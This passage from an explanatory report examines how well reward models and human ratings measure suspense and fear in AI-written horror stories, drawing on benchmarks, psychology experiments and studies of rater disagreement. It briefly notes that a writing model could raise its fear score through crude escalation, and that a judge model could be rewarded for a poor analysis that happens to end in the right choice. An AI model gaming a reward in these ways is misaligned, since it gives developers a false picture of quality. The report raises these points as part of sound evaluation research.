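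The reward model was much less successful with new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six crowd workers then compared these pairs and preferred the model's top pick only 56.4 percent of the time, although the best and worst of 64 stories should have been fairly easy to tell apart. Perhaps the stories were too alike for people to have a clear preference. Fein and colleagues count the result as evidence that the model works on AI-written stories, but it is weak evidence, and a developer would need a better result before using the model to choose between drafts.

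They also tested the model on five other collections of writing preferences, most of them involving AI text. It scored between 47 and 54 percent on four of them, where guessing would score 50. One of the four came from the expert judgements in *Art or Artifice?*, so predicting Reddit votes well didn't help the model predict what those experts thought.

### When neither text has obvious mistakes

A reward model could do well on many tests just by spotting bad grammar or a story that ignores its prompt. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove that shortcut. Twenty language models wrote responses in 51 genres, and an automatic screen discarded those with serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores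 differed by at least a point.

The resulting test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7 percent and 14 general-purpose judges averaged 53.9 percent, both barely better than guessing. The best general-purpose judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7 percent in English, while OpenAI's o3 got 48.1.

Some doubts remain about the scalar models' average. Two of the four have identical English results, including the decimals, in all eight genre groups, which suggests a copying error. The researchers also describe the pairs as matched for length, but the winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840.

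Ying and colleagues emphasize how unstable the models were across genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 80 percent on English poetry (20 of 25 poems) and 34.8 percent on scripts (8 of 23). With samples this small, a few different verdicts would have narrowed the gap considerably. The variation is probably real, since several judges did badly on the scripts, but its size is uncertain.

The test covers 15 kinds of fiction, including "Suspense / Mystery" but not horror, and the published results combine all 15. The general-purpose judges' accuracy on English fiction as a whole ranged from 40.8 to 71.0 percent. Each genre has only 20 to 40 pairs, so a separate accuracy figure for suspense would have a margin of error of at least 15 percentage points.

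### Does it help to write out the reasons?

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, did far better than the other reward models on WritingPreferenceBench, with 81.8 percent accuracy in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative writing may require this reasoning step. Yet the other two reward models of the same type reached only 56.8 and 62.5 percent in English, and reasoning was almost unrelated to accuracy among the general-purpose judges. On Reddit stories, Fein and colleagues found that adding written reasons reduced a generative model's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent.

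The 2026 storytelling model from the Chinese company Alibaba supports reasoning. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained it roughly as follows:

1. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations and chose the better of each.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair and gave its own verdict, with the stories in both orders.
3. The researchers kept about 1,400 pairs on which Gemini matched the screenwriter both times, and trained their model to imitate those analyses.
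4. The model then practised on the remaining pairs, plus others on which several AI judges agreed. It earned a reward of +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one.

On 500 new pairs that screenwriters had labelled, the largest version matched the labels 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.0 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1 percent for a scalar model of the same size. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the lead over the scalar model is much more certain than the lead over Claude.

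The practice in the final step raised the largest version's accuracy by 5.2 points. That may help explain the conflict with LitBench, where the reasoning models learned only by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations. This is a guess, because the two projects also used different stories and different people's preferences.

A written analysis can be useful to a developer even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because a person can check it. If the model chooses the bloody version of Joan's evening for its "mounting dread", a reader can disagree. But the reward in the final step depended only on the choice, so a model could earn it with a poor analysis that happened to end in the right one. Li and colleagues' 68 percent therefore applies only to the choices.

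### Picking the best of several stories

A developer can use a reward model without training another model on its scores. The writing model produces several stories, and the user sees only the one the reward model picks. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that resembles this use more closely than a choice between two stories does. The judge has to find the preferred story in each of 1,133 sets of four, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

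GPT-4o scored highest among existing models, at 66.3 percent. Several scalar reward models scored below chance, including one at 14.9 percent, so they must often have favoured a story that the test counted as inferior. Xia and colleagues' own scalar model, StoryReward-Qwen, reached 75.0 percent.

For most of the labels in the test, four language models ranked the stories and people checked the result. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. Checking a ranking is easier than making one, but people may be more likely to accept a ranking they are shown. An AI judge's high score on the test could therefore partly reflect agreement with other AI judges.

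Only about 6,000 of the roughly 100,000 pairs used to train StoryReward-Qwen were based on actual readership figures. For another 30,000, a language model made a human-written story worse, for instance by changing only the ending. This technique is promising for suspense. A developer could have a model remove the forewarning from published ghost stories, or reveal the ghost too soon, to create pairs that differ in little else. People would still have to confirm that the altered stories were less frightening. Xia and colleagues checked only 20 pairs to test their assumption that the original was better.

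The researchers then tested StoryReward on choosing among new stories. A language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward's choice was the worse one in fewer than 30 percent of cases. This is better evidence for a developer than accuracy on existing pairs of stories, because it tests the model on the task it would be used for.

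### What accuracy shows about fear

None of these tests measured which story frightened people more. LitBench counted votes, and WritingPreferenceBench used a scale of creative quality. StoryAlign's five dimensions were coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance. The screenwriters considered dramatic impact, which is closer to fright, but only as one of several reasons for a single overall choice.

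A model's overall accuracy can also be high even if it fails completely on horror. Suppose horror makes up 5 percent of a test's pairs and a model guesses at random on all of them. If it gets 79.5 percent of the other pairs right, its overall accuracy will be 78 percent, the same as that of the best LitBench models. A developer should therefore ask for accuracy on horror alone, measured on enough pairs to make the figure meaningful.

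Even that would measure which horror story people preferred, and someone may prefer a funny or elegant ghost story to a frightening one. A general reward model is still useful as a check on quality. If a new version of the writing model scores higher for fear but much lower for general preference, it may have raised its fear score through crude escalation, and somebody should read the stories.

A developer could use the same method to predict fear by asking readers which of two stories frightened them more. The Bradley-Terry formula would then turn their choices into fear scores. Shelley's creators did something similar in 2017 by training a program on people's ratings of scariness. Collecting choices for 4,000 pairs, about as many as the screenwriters labelled, would take some 1,300 hours if each pair took 20 minutes to read. At $12 an hour, one opinion per pair would cost $16,000, less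 than half as much as the ten-version comparison.

The test pairs would need as much care as the training pairs. If the more frightening story is usually also the longer or gorier one, a model can score well by measuring length or gore. Some pairs should be as alike as the plain and forewarned versions of Joan's evening, and others should pair a quiet story that frightened readers with a gory one that didn't.

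## Does more threat make a story more suspenseful or more enjoyable?

The bloody version of Joan's evening contains more threat than the forewarned one. If extra threat reliably made readers tenser, and they enjoyed the story more as a result, a model that kept adding armed attackers would be doing what its user wanted.

Adding threat to a story can lower Joan's chances, make losing worse, or just add gore. Readers may become more frightened without feeling more suspense, or feel more of both and enjoy the story less. Researchers have mostly tested these links one at a time and have found different patterns.

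### How bad the odds should look

In 1982, the communication researchers Comisky and Bryant made several versions of a filmed chase, varying how likely the hero seemed to survive and how much viewers were encouraged to like him. Viewers reported the most suspense when they put his chances of survival at about 1 in 100, and the least when his survival or failure looked certain. They also felt more suspense when they liked him more.

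This is awkward for Ely and colleagues' formula, which scores suspense by how much readers expect their beliefs to change. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) summarises it as the variance of the outcomes under the reader's beliefs. If the hero's chance of survival is p and the next moment will settle his fate, the score is

2 × p × (1 − p)

No other next moment could score higher at those odds, so the formula's best case can be set beside what viewers reported:

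| Hero's chance of survival | Highest possible score | Viewers' suspense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Lowest |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | Highest |
| 1 in 4 | 0.375 | In between |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | In between |
| Certain | 0 | Lowest |

The formula is right about the two certain cases and badly wrong about the hero with one chance in a hundred.

Its scores are even lower when the next moment won't settle anything. Suppose Joan has a 0.05 chance of surviving, and the next paragraph will either reduce that to 0 or double it to 0.1. Her chance changes by 0.05 either way, which squared is 0.0025. Adding the same amount for her chance of death gives a score of 0.005. The earlier example, where her chances were even, scored 0.32, which is 64 times as high.

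A defender of the formula could reply that it concerns what viewers really expect. Viewers who say a hero has one chance in a hundred may still expect him to live, because they know film heroes usually escape. If so, a developer can't work out suspense from the odds in the story. The developer would have to ask readers both how bad Joan's situation looks and whether they think she will survive.

*Confronting a Paradox* (Delatorre, León and colleagues, 2018) compares Comisky and Bryant's result with a 1970 experiment in which Epstein and Roupenian measured heart rate and skin conductance while people waited to learn whether they would receive an unpleasant stimulus. Reactions were strongest when the probability of receiving it was 5 percent or less.

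Both results count against the formula, but the hero of the chase was almost sure to fail, while Epstein and Roupenian's participants were almost sure to be spared the shock. If Joan's readers are like the viewers of the chase, the writer should make her death look likely. If they are more like people waiting for a shock, a small chance of something dreadful is enough, and raising it could even reduce the tension. The chase is the better guide for fiction because its viewers, like readers, were worrying about somebody else. The laboratory evidence is also mixed. Delatorre and colleagues cite other work in which heart rate rose with probability, and heart rate is an unreliable measure of suspense.

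### Whether stakes can repair the formula

Ely and colleagues' formula can give more weight to outcomes that matter more. A weight of 64 would raise Joan's score from 0.005 to 0.32.

Some weighting is clearly needed. The psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins describe suspense as a mixture of fear, hope and uncertainty. On their account, high stakes can make up for low uncertainty, but there is no suspense without both stakes and uncertainty. Comisky and Bryant's finding about the likeable hero fits this, since viewers presumably cared more about what happened to him.

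However, weighting doesn't explain why suspense peaked at 1 in 100. The hero's life was at stake in every version of the chase, so all the scores would be multiplied by the same weight. An even chance would still score highest, at about 25 times the score for a 1 in 100 chance. To explain the peak, the weight would have to grow as the hero's chances shrank. To test that fairly, researchers would need to measure how much viewers cared separately from how tense they felt.

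Ortony, Clore and Collins's account suggests a simpler explanation. Fear grows as a bad outcome becomes more likely, so when a hero has one chance in a hundred, viewers feel a great deal of fear but can still hope. When that last chance disappears, they lose hope and feel dread. This explanation fits the chase well, but it doesn't specify how little hope is enough. Cheong and Young, who built a story-arranging program called Suspenser, simply adopted 1 in 100 as the best chance of success to give a protagonist.

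In the bloody version, the first man probably adds suspense if readers think Joan might still reach the door, but the second could remove it by convincing them that she can't. The writer might do better to tell readers when something will happen. De Wied, whose work Delatorre and colleagues review, proposed that viewers feel more suspense when they are more certain about when the outcome will come, as with Hitchcock's clock.

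### How people can feel suspense about a known ending

If suspense disappears when the outcome is certain, people shouldn't feel it in a film they have seen before. Many report that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* sets out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. Suspense requires uncertainty.
2. Somebody who knows how a story ends is not uncertain about it.
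3. People feel suspense in some stories when they know how they end.

Robert Yanal denies that people feel suspense about endings they know. He argues that those who report it have either forgotten part of the story or mistaken another feeling, such as anticipation, for suspense. But nobody has shown how this anticipation feels any different. His definition of suspense rules out known endings from the start, and a developer's readers would still be gripped, whatever the feeling is called.

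Richard Gerrig argues that people can know an ending and still feel uncertain while they are absorbed in the story. He reasons that real events never repeat exactly, so we didn't evolve a habit of searching our memory for how the present one ends. In experiments reported in *Suspense in the absence of uncertainty* (1989), people read short stories that put an obstacle in the way of a well-known outcome, such as George Washington's election as the first US president. Afterwards they had more trouble confirming that the outcome had happened. This is good evidence that a story can briefly interfere with what people know, but hesitating over a fact isn't the same as feeling suspense. The theory also seems to suit a quick shock better than a film such as *Speed*, where each danger lasts for minutes and viewers have time to remember the ending.

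Aaron Smuts, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, thinks we feel suspense when we want to affect what is about to happen and can't, even if we already know the outcome. In *Rear Window*, a man with a broken leg watches through binoculars as his girlfriend searches a killer's flat and the killer comes home. The man is as helpless as the audience. Smuts's theory would explain why the office scene in *Psycho* can be more suspenseful the second time, when viewers know what Norman Bates is going to do and want to tell Marion to leave. It works less well for a lottery, where Smuts accepts that uncertainty is essential.

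The philosopher Noël Carroll takes a position between these, arguing that to feel suspense, viewers only have to imagine that the ending is open, as they imagine everything else in a story. This is plausible for many old favourites, but it doesn't explain why knowing the ending would make the *Psycho* scene more suspenseful than it was on first viewing.

If Smuts or Carroll is right, a score based on what readers don't know will miss some suspense. Martin reports that spoilers appear to have little effect on suspense or enjoyment in horror films, which also suggests that suspense doesn't depend only on uncertainty.

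### Reading the same story twice

Delatorre and colleagues tested this question with a prose story. With help from a novelist, they wrote about a child who will die without a liver transplant. Two men are carrying the liver through the hospital in a case when one slips on a wet floor, and the case looks broken. Doctors examine the liver. In one ending it is still usable and the child lives, and in the other the child dies.

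The researchers divided the story into 12 passages of one to three sentences. Some readers learned the ending in the first passage and others only in the last. The story also came in a longer version written like a novel and a shorter one written like a news report. Sixty-eight students at the University of Cadiz each read one version twice in a row, rating how much suspense they felt after every passage on a nine-point scale of pictures.

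On the first reading, average suspense was 4.79 when the ending was withheld and 4.12 when it was revealed, so uncertainty seemed to increase suspense. But average suspense rose from 4.46 on the first reading to 4.91 on the second, when everybody knew the ending. The increase was largest near the end, when the doctors examined the liver and the average rose from 5.91 to 6.97.

Delatorre and colleagues conclude that uncertainty affects readers' emotions but isn't part of suspense. They link uncertainty to curiosity and suspense to anticipation, and argue that readers' ratings mix the two.

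The benefit of withholding the ending came entirely from the longer version, where revealing it cut average suspense from 5.95 to 4.01. In the shorter version, revealing it raised suspense slightly, from 3.81 to 4.23. Averaging the two versions hides this difference, and a developer who tested only the shorter one could easily get the opposite answer. The researchers aren't sure why the versions differ, but they suggest that knowing the outcome may have more effect when events come quickly, or that people read the long version less carefully the second time.

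The study is weaker evidence than its statistics make it appear. The researchers analysed about 1,600 ratings as though each were independent, but the ratings came from 68 people, and someone who gives one passage a 7 is likely to rate the next one highly too. The second reading also always came after the first, and no group read a different story for comparison, so some of the increase may come from practice with the scale. The abstract mentions physiological responses, but the paper reports none and lists their absence as a limitation.

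Still, an average of nearly 7 out of 9 would be hard to explain if knowing the ending eliminated suspense. The safest conclusion is that uncertainty often adds to suspense but isn't always necessary, so a low uncertainty score doesn't prove that a story lacks suspense.

### Whether people enjoy being more frightened

Readers seem to value suspense. Delatorre and colleagues cite a study by Schraw and colleagues in which suspense explained about 34 percent of the variation in how interesting readers found literary texts, more than any other factor. Research on fear and enjoyment has focused mostly on films and haunted attractions, so its findings are only suggestive for prose.

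The best-known study took place in a haunted house in Vejle, Denmark. Marc Malmdorf Andersen and colleagues, in *Playing With Fear* (2020), put heart-rate monitors on 110 visitors aged 12 to 57 and filmed them at the most frightening points. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear*, the attraction had nearly 50 rooms, and independent coders analysed the visitors' behaviour in the recordings.

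Visitors also rated their fear and enjoyment at three jump scares, including a man in a pig's head with a chainsaw. In *Not too scary, not too tame* (Warren, 2020), the ratings formed an inverted U, with enjoyment rising with fear up to around 6 on a scale from 0 to 9 and then falling. Enjoyment was also highest among people whose heart rate fluctuated moderately over a few seconds. Reported fear, by contrast, rose linearly with larger heart-rate fluctuations over the visit.

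The finding counts against a rule that more fear is always better, but it doesn't justify making everything milder, because more fear went with more enjoyment over about two-thirds of the scale. The researchers didn't assign visitors to gentler or harsher versions of the house, so people who reported a 9 may dislike being chased and might not have enjoyed a gentler version either. The result is also weak evidence about slow suspense, because all three rated moments were jump scares.

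*Surfing uncertainty with screams*, a theoretical paper from 2024, suggests that the peak occurs because people enjoy uncertainty about a threat when they can resolve it. A reader might enjoy working out what the creak on Joan's stairs means, but not a rush of attacks too confusing to follow.

Not every study finds a peak in enjoyment. *How movies move us* cites a study in which the men with the strongest stress responses to a horror film liked it most. Perhaps the film wasn't frightening enough for their enjoyment to start falling. But if researchers treat every rise in enjoyment as the first half of an inverted U, no result can contradict the theory. To test it, they would need to use stories frightening enough to show the downturn, if there is one.

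### Whether gore adds anything

Kiss, Deak and colleagues (2024), in *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film*, separated fear from disgust. They recruited 558 people online, most of whom liked horror, and showed them ten film clips of 20 to 30 seconds each. There were two clips for each of five kinds of horror. People rated every clip from 1 to 5, with these averages:

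| Kind of horror | Fearfulness | Disgust | Excitement | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paranormal | 3.80 | 1.46 | 4.09 | 3.62 |
| Psychological | 2.73 | 1.32 | 3.83 | 2.96 |
| Monster | 2.57 | 2.07 | 3.12 | 2.95 |
| Killer | 2.57 | 2.69 | 2.85 | 2.53 |
| Gore | 2.36 | 3.50 | 2.66 | 2.32 |

The gore clips were the most disgusting and the least frightening, exciting and enjoyable. The researchers used only two clips of each kind, so this result may partly reflect which films they chose. Everybody also saw the clips in the same order, and cutting a gory scene to half a minute removes the story that might have made people care about the victim.

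The main analysis compared people rather than clips. Those who found the clips more frightening overall also found them more exciting and enjoyable. Those who found them more disgusting enjoyed them less, but disgust had no clear effect on excitement. The link between fear and enjoyment was modest (0.22, on a scale where 1 is a very strong link), and some of it may come from people who give high ratings to everything. Kiss and colleagues fitted only straight lines, so they couldn't have found an inverted U.

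Martin's review also gives little support to the idea that audiences enjoy extra gore. In one experiment, researchers showed 400 people clips from five television programmes with the graphic violence intact, toned down or removed, and viewers enjoyed the versions without violence more. But these viewers weren't necessarily horror fans. Other studies in the review found that people with low empathy preferred graphic horror, and that men tended to enjoy horror more than women did. Thrill-seekers often enjoyed it more too, although Kiss and colleagues found no separate effect of thrill-seeking.

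How the threat ends may also matter. The psychologist Dolf Zillmann argued that much of the pleasure of suspense comes from relief when the danger passes, and that more distress beforehand produces greater relief. In an early experiment that Martin describes, people liked suspenseful programmes best when the ending resolved the threat. They still preferred high suspense to low when it didn't, but by a smaller margin. Another study found unresolved horror just as enjoyable as resolved horror, and plenty of successful horror films leave the monster alive. Martin warns that many of these studies were small and used very different films. Relief is one source of enjoyment, but a developer shouldn't mark down every story that leaves the threat unresolved.

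### How a score should respond to more threat

A developer can check a suspense score by writing several versions of Joan's evening. In the first, the telephone works. In the second, the line is dead. In the third, the back door is locked, and in the last, the man has caught her and no help can come. Another set would keep her chances of escaping the same and add only blood and screaming. A different group of readers for each version would estimate her chances, say how much they care about her, and rate suspense, fear, disgust and enjoyment separately.

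The evidence from the chase suggests that a valid suspense score should rise as Joan's chances of survival shrink, then fall once readers no longer expect her to survive. A fear score may not fall at that point, since readers can still be terrified for her. Adding blood that changes neither her chances nor how much readers care should increase disgust but barely affect the suspense score.

Enjoyment may peak before fear does, so the developer should compare average enjoyment at every level of threat instead of fitting a straight line. The developer should locate each peak from readers' own ratings, because nobody has established that the peaks found in a film chase and a Danish haunted house apply to written stories. If an automatic suspense score keeps rising with threat after readers' suspense has started to fall, the developer shouldn't use it to choose between drafts.

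## Is disagreement between readers an error or a finding?

An average rating can hide disagreement between readers. Suppose readers rate two ghost stories for fear on a scale from 1 to 9. Everyone gives the first story, about a lighthouse, a 5. Half the readers give the second story, about a doll, a 1 because dolls don't bother them, and the other half give it a 9. Both stories average 5, though no reader found the doll story moderately frightening.

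On one view, readers are all measuring the same thing with varying accuracy, so a developer should train them better, recruit more of them and average their ratings. On the other, a story really frightens some people and not others, depending on their taste, fearfulness, culture and experience, and averaging hides these differences, which the developer needs to know about.

### How the two stories would score

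| | Lighthouse story | Doll story |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 4 |
| Readers who find it the scarier of the two | 50% | 50% |

Only the spread of ratings distinguishes the doll story from the lighthouse story. The head-to-head vote is a tie, because readers who gave the doll story a 9 choose it and readers who gave it a 1 choose the lighthouse story.

A reward model learns from votes like these, but it compares each story with many others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when voters differ, a Bradley-Terry model ranks items by their average share of votes against all the others. Election theorists call this rule the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

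Which story the model scores higher therefore depends on the other stories in the training set. Suppose the set has 80 mild stories that everyone rates 3 and 20 frightening ones that everyone rates 7. The lighthouse story gets 80 percent of the votes and the doll story gets 50 percent, so the model scores the lighthouse story higher. With 20 mild stories and 80 frightening ones, the lighthouse story gets 20 percent and the doll story still gets 50, so the model scores the doll story higher.

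Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. When readers split evenly, that choice depends on who is on the panel. If 60 percent of readers give the doll story a 9 and the rest give it a 1, its mean is 5.8, but the majority of a large panel will put it above a story that everyone rates 8. If only 40 percent give it a 9, the majority will put it below a story that everyone rates 2. A reward model trained on majority votes could therefore score the doll story high or low because of a modest change in who took part.

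### The case for treating disagreement as error

Readers make mistakes because they skip lines, get tired or misunderstand scales. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), a paper on writing instructions for crowd workers, explains that simple methods such as majority voting can remove random mistakes if they are fairly rare and independent. These methods can't remove a mistake that many readers share. For example, if half the readers of the doll story thought that 1 meant "most frightening", recruiting more readers would reproduce the same split.

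In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), Chhun, Colombo and colleagues measured how well crowd workers agree about stories. Their dataset, HANNA, has 96 prompts, each with one story by a human and ten by older story-writing programs. Three workers rated each of the 1,056 stories from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The last column gives the reliability of the three workers' average rating, where 1 is perfect.

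| Criterion | What the workers rated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How elaborate the story is | 0.56 |
| Relevance | How well it matches its prompt | 0.48 |
| Engagement | How much the reader engaged with it | 0.46 |
| Empathy | How well the reader understood the character's emotions | 0.34 |
| Coherence | How much it makes sense | 0.29 |
| Surprise | How surprising the ending is | 0.28 |

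Individual workers agreed even less than this, because averaging three ratings removes some of the error. In one prompt, a dead exterminator must fight every creature he killed. The workers rated the complexity of the human-written story 1, 3 and 4.

More raters would make the scores more reliable. By the formula Amabile used for panels of judges, surprise would need 18 workers per story to reach a reliability of 0.70, and complexity would need six. In HANNA, each worker's ratings of a story cost $0.28, so 18 workers would cost about $5 a story instead of $0.84 for three.

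Averaging over many stories also helps if the aim is to compare models. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel had language models rate the HANNA stories. Story by story, the models' ratings correlated only weakly or moderately with people's, but the two sets of ratings ranked the story-writing programs very similarly, because averaging had cancelled out most of the errors on single stories. It would also have cancelled out any real differences between readers, but that doesn't matter if the developer only wants to know which model is better on average.

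Some disagreement also disappears when people reconsider. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored texts for subjectivity. On a subset of 250 texts, no two annotators' scores correlated above 0.24. When two of them scored those texts again, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, higher than either person's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). Much of the original disagreement can't have reflected settled opinions. But the subset included texts on which the annotators had differed by more than 50 points, and such extreme differences tend to shrink on a second attempt anyway.

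### The case for treating disagreement as a finding

People can also disagree about two texts without anyone making a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections of paired chatbot answers in which at least three people judged each pair. The judges disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of pairs in one collection and 24 percent in the other. In samples of these disagreements, the researchers linked over 75 percent to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. In one pair, the judges chose between two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

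These are the researchers' own explanations, so they don't prove that the judges would have stood by their choices. The finding about reward models is firmer. When most judges called a pair a tie, Skywork, a leading reward model, still gave the higher-scoring one an average 76 percent chance of being preferred, compared with 84 percent when the judges clearly agreed on a winner.

Groups of readers can also disagree with each other. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas) asked 60 people and 60 language models for stories of up to five sentences, each using three given words such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two experts rated all 431 usable stories for creativity from 1 to 5, and 96 non-experts rated 273 of them.

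| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |

Averaging the experts' and non-experts' creativity ratings gives the human and AI stories about 3.0 each, so they would appear equally creative even though both groups saw a large difference. The same reversal occurred for surprise, with experts rating the human stories more surprising (3.20 against 1.68) and non-experts rating the AI stories more surprising (2.96 against 2.21).

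Non-experts gave higher creativity ratings to stories with a larger vocabulary, while experts favoured stories that were unlike the others written from the same words. This difference may partly reflect how much each group read, not just their taste. Each non-expert read about 14 stories, but the experts read hundreds, enough for anyone to tire of the themes and phrases that the AI stories repeated, such as "in the heart of the". The experts, two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, were also right 94 percent of the time when they guessed whether a person or an AI had written a story, so prejudice against AI could have affected their ratings.

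In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno looked for differences between readers in five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a model to predict that reader's preferences from 17 features of the stories, such as sentence length and variation in sentiment. They then grouped readers whose models used similar features. One group, mostly lay readers, put more weight on readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, while the other, mostly experts, put more on the range of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in sentiment.

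Readers preferred the AI story in between 2 percent of comparisons, for the experts in *Art or Artifice?*, and 58 percent, for business students. But the experts compared AI stories with stories from the *New Yorker*, while the students compared AI film synopses with synopses by average writers. Because experts and lay readers never read the same texts, the differences between their judgments may partly reflect the texts.

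*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* avoids this problem, because Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon showed both kinds of reader the same pairs of excerpts. In each pair, a trained writer and an AI had imitated the same well-known author in up to 450 words. Three readers with graduate training in writing and about 20 general readers judged every pair without knowing who had written what. This is how often they thought the AI excerpt was better written:

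| AI excerpts | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From a prompt alone | 27% | 57% |
| After fine-tuning on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The first row follows from the published odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. A developer who tested the prompted models on trained readers would have concluded that people wrote better, but general readers preferred the AI. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, general readers by a wider margin. A gap between audiences on one model's writing may therefore not carry over to the next model.

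General readers agreed with one another about the prompted excerpts only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.08), but over 2,850 judgements they preferred the AI far too often for chance to explain it.

This is the best evidence here that different readers want different things from the same text, but it concerns literary imitation, and none of these studies covered fear. People react to horror so differently that they may disagree even more about fear than about quality, but these numbers don't measure how much more.

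### Asking the same reader again

The simplest way to tell carelessness from a real difference is to have people rate the same story twice, some time apart. If the readers who gave the doll story a 1 or a 9 give it the same score again, the split is real. If many of them move from one end of the scale to the other, it was mostly noise.

With enough stories, two correlations give a rough estimate:

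lasting personal difference ≈ (correlation with one's own earlier ratings) − (correlation with other readers' ratings)

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings twice, a week apart. Each woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 on average, but different women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2. So roughly a fifth of the variation was shared taste, half was lasting personal taste, and the rest was error or a change of mind.

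The average rating of each painting nevertheless had a reliability of 0.92, because so many women had rated it.

*Consistency is Key* (2023), a review of studies in which people label text, found that researchers rarely report how consistent raters are with themselves. No worker in HANNA rated the same story twice, so the low reliability for surprise could come from differences in taste, carelessness or both. In the follow-up study, a language model, Beluga-13B, rated every story three times, and its reliability was between 0.80 and 0.93. Those figures measure the model's agreement with itself, while the human figures measure agreement between people, so they don't show that people are less consistent raters than the model.

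Repeating the test is harder with stories than with paintings, because readers already know what the doll does the second time. In the liver-transplant experiment, suspense rose on the second reading. An equal rise for every story and reader wouldn't affect the correlations, but a twist that works only once would. Waiting several weeks between readings should help, and the developer needs only a sample of the readers to return. If a fifth of them return, ratings will cost about a fifth more.

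Consistency doesn't guarantee care, either. Someone who clicks 5 every time is consistent, and so is someone who always reads the scale backwards. HANNA rejected ratings made in under 30 seconds and asked workers to name the first character mentioned. For the forewarned version of Joan's evening, a developer could ask where the man was sitting. A reader who gives the story a 1 and can't answer probably missed the opening, while one who answers "on the attic stairs" and gives it a 1 wasn't frightened.

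### What each remedy costs

The most obvious remedy is to collect more ratings of each story. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) used ten readers per story, told them to report the suspense they personally felt, and took the mean. Three readers would be too few for the doll story, because they have a one in four chance of all agreeing and their average can only be 1, 3.7, 6.3 or 9, never the true mean of 5. With ten readers, the average would typically be off by about 1.3 points, and with 100 by about 0.4. Halving the error takes four times as many readers. Adding readers doesn't reduce the spread of the ratings, whose standard deviation stays near 4, so the developer needs the individual ratings to see the split.

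A developer can also train a model to predict the whole distribution of ratings, which should show a cluster at 5 for the lighthouse story and clusters at 1 and 9 for the doll story. Zhang and colleagues' version scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models at telling pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Training such a model requires several ratings for each story. The developer also has to decide how to use the predictions, since training a story-writing model to raise the mean rating would favour different stories from training it to raise the share of readers who give at least a 7.

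Another option is to predict each reader's ratings separately. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that put a person's past ratings into a language model's prompt to predict their next one, then combined these individual predictions into a distribution. The system won both parts of a competition on modelling disagreement, though the competition did not involve stories.

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each read 100 pairs of 150-word fiction passages and choose one passage from each pair. Readers of the same pairs agreed at a kappa of only 0.14. Models trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8 percent accuracy, while a model trained on majority choices predicted the majority with 67.7 percent accuracy.

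That comparison favors the personal models. The researchers tested each one on about ten pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. If a model guessed at random in ten independent rounds, its best score would be about 74 percent on a test that small, but only about 55 percent on the 200 or so pairs used to test the majority model. Successive rounds of training aren't independent, so choosing the best round probably raised the scores by less than this. Simpler personal models that weren't selected this way still beat the 55 to 56 percent scored by language models shown five of the person's choices. Personal taste therefore seems somewhat predictable, but 75.8 percent is too high an estimate.

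Each new reader also has to supply examples, and questionnaire answers about taste were of limited use in predicting people's choices. Chung and colleagues got about 70 percent accuracy from 15 pairs, using the same method, which overstates accuracy. Fifteen pairs of 3,000-word ghost stories would total 90,000 words, about the length of a novel, and few users would read that much to set up an app.

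Reporting results separately for each audience requires more readers but no new model. The earlier example needed 64 readers per version to detect a one-point difference, so each audience needs 64 readers per version. Detecting a one-point difference between two audiences in how much they prefer one version takes about 128 readers for each combination of audience and version, or 512 in all. Expert readers also cost more. The readers with graduate training earned $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs, while general readers earned about $15 an hour.

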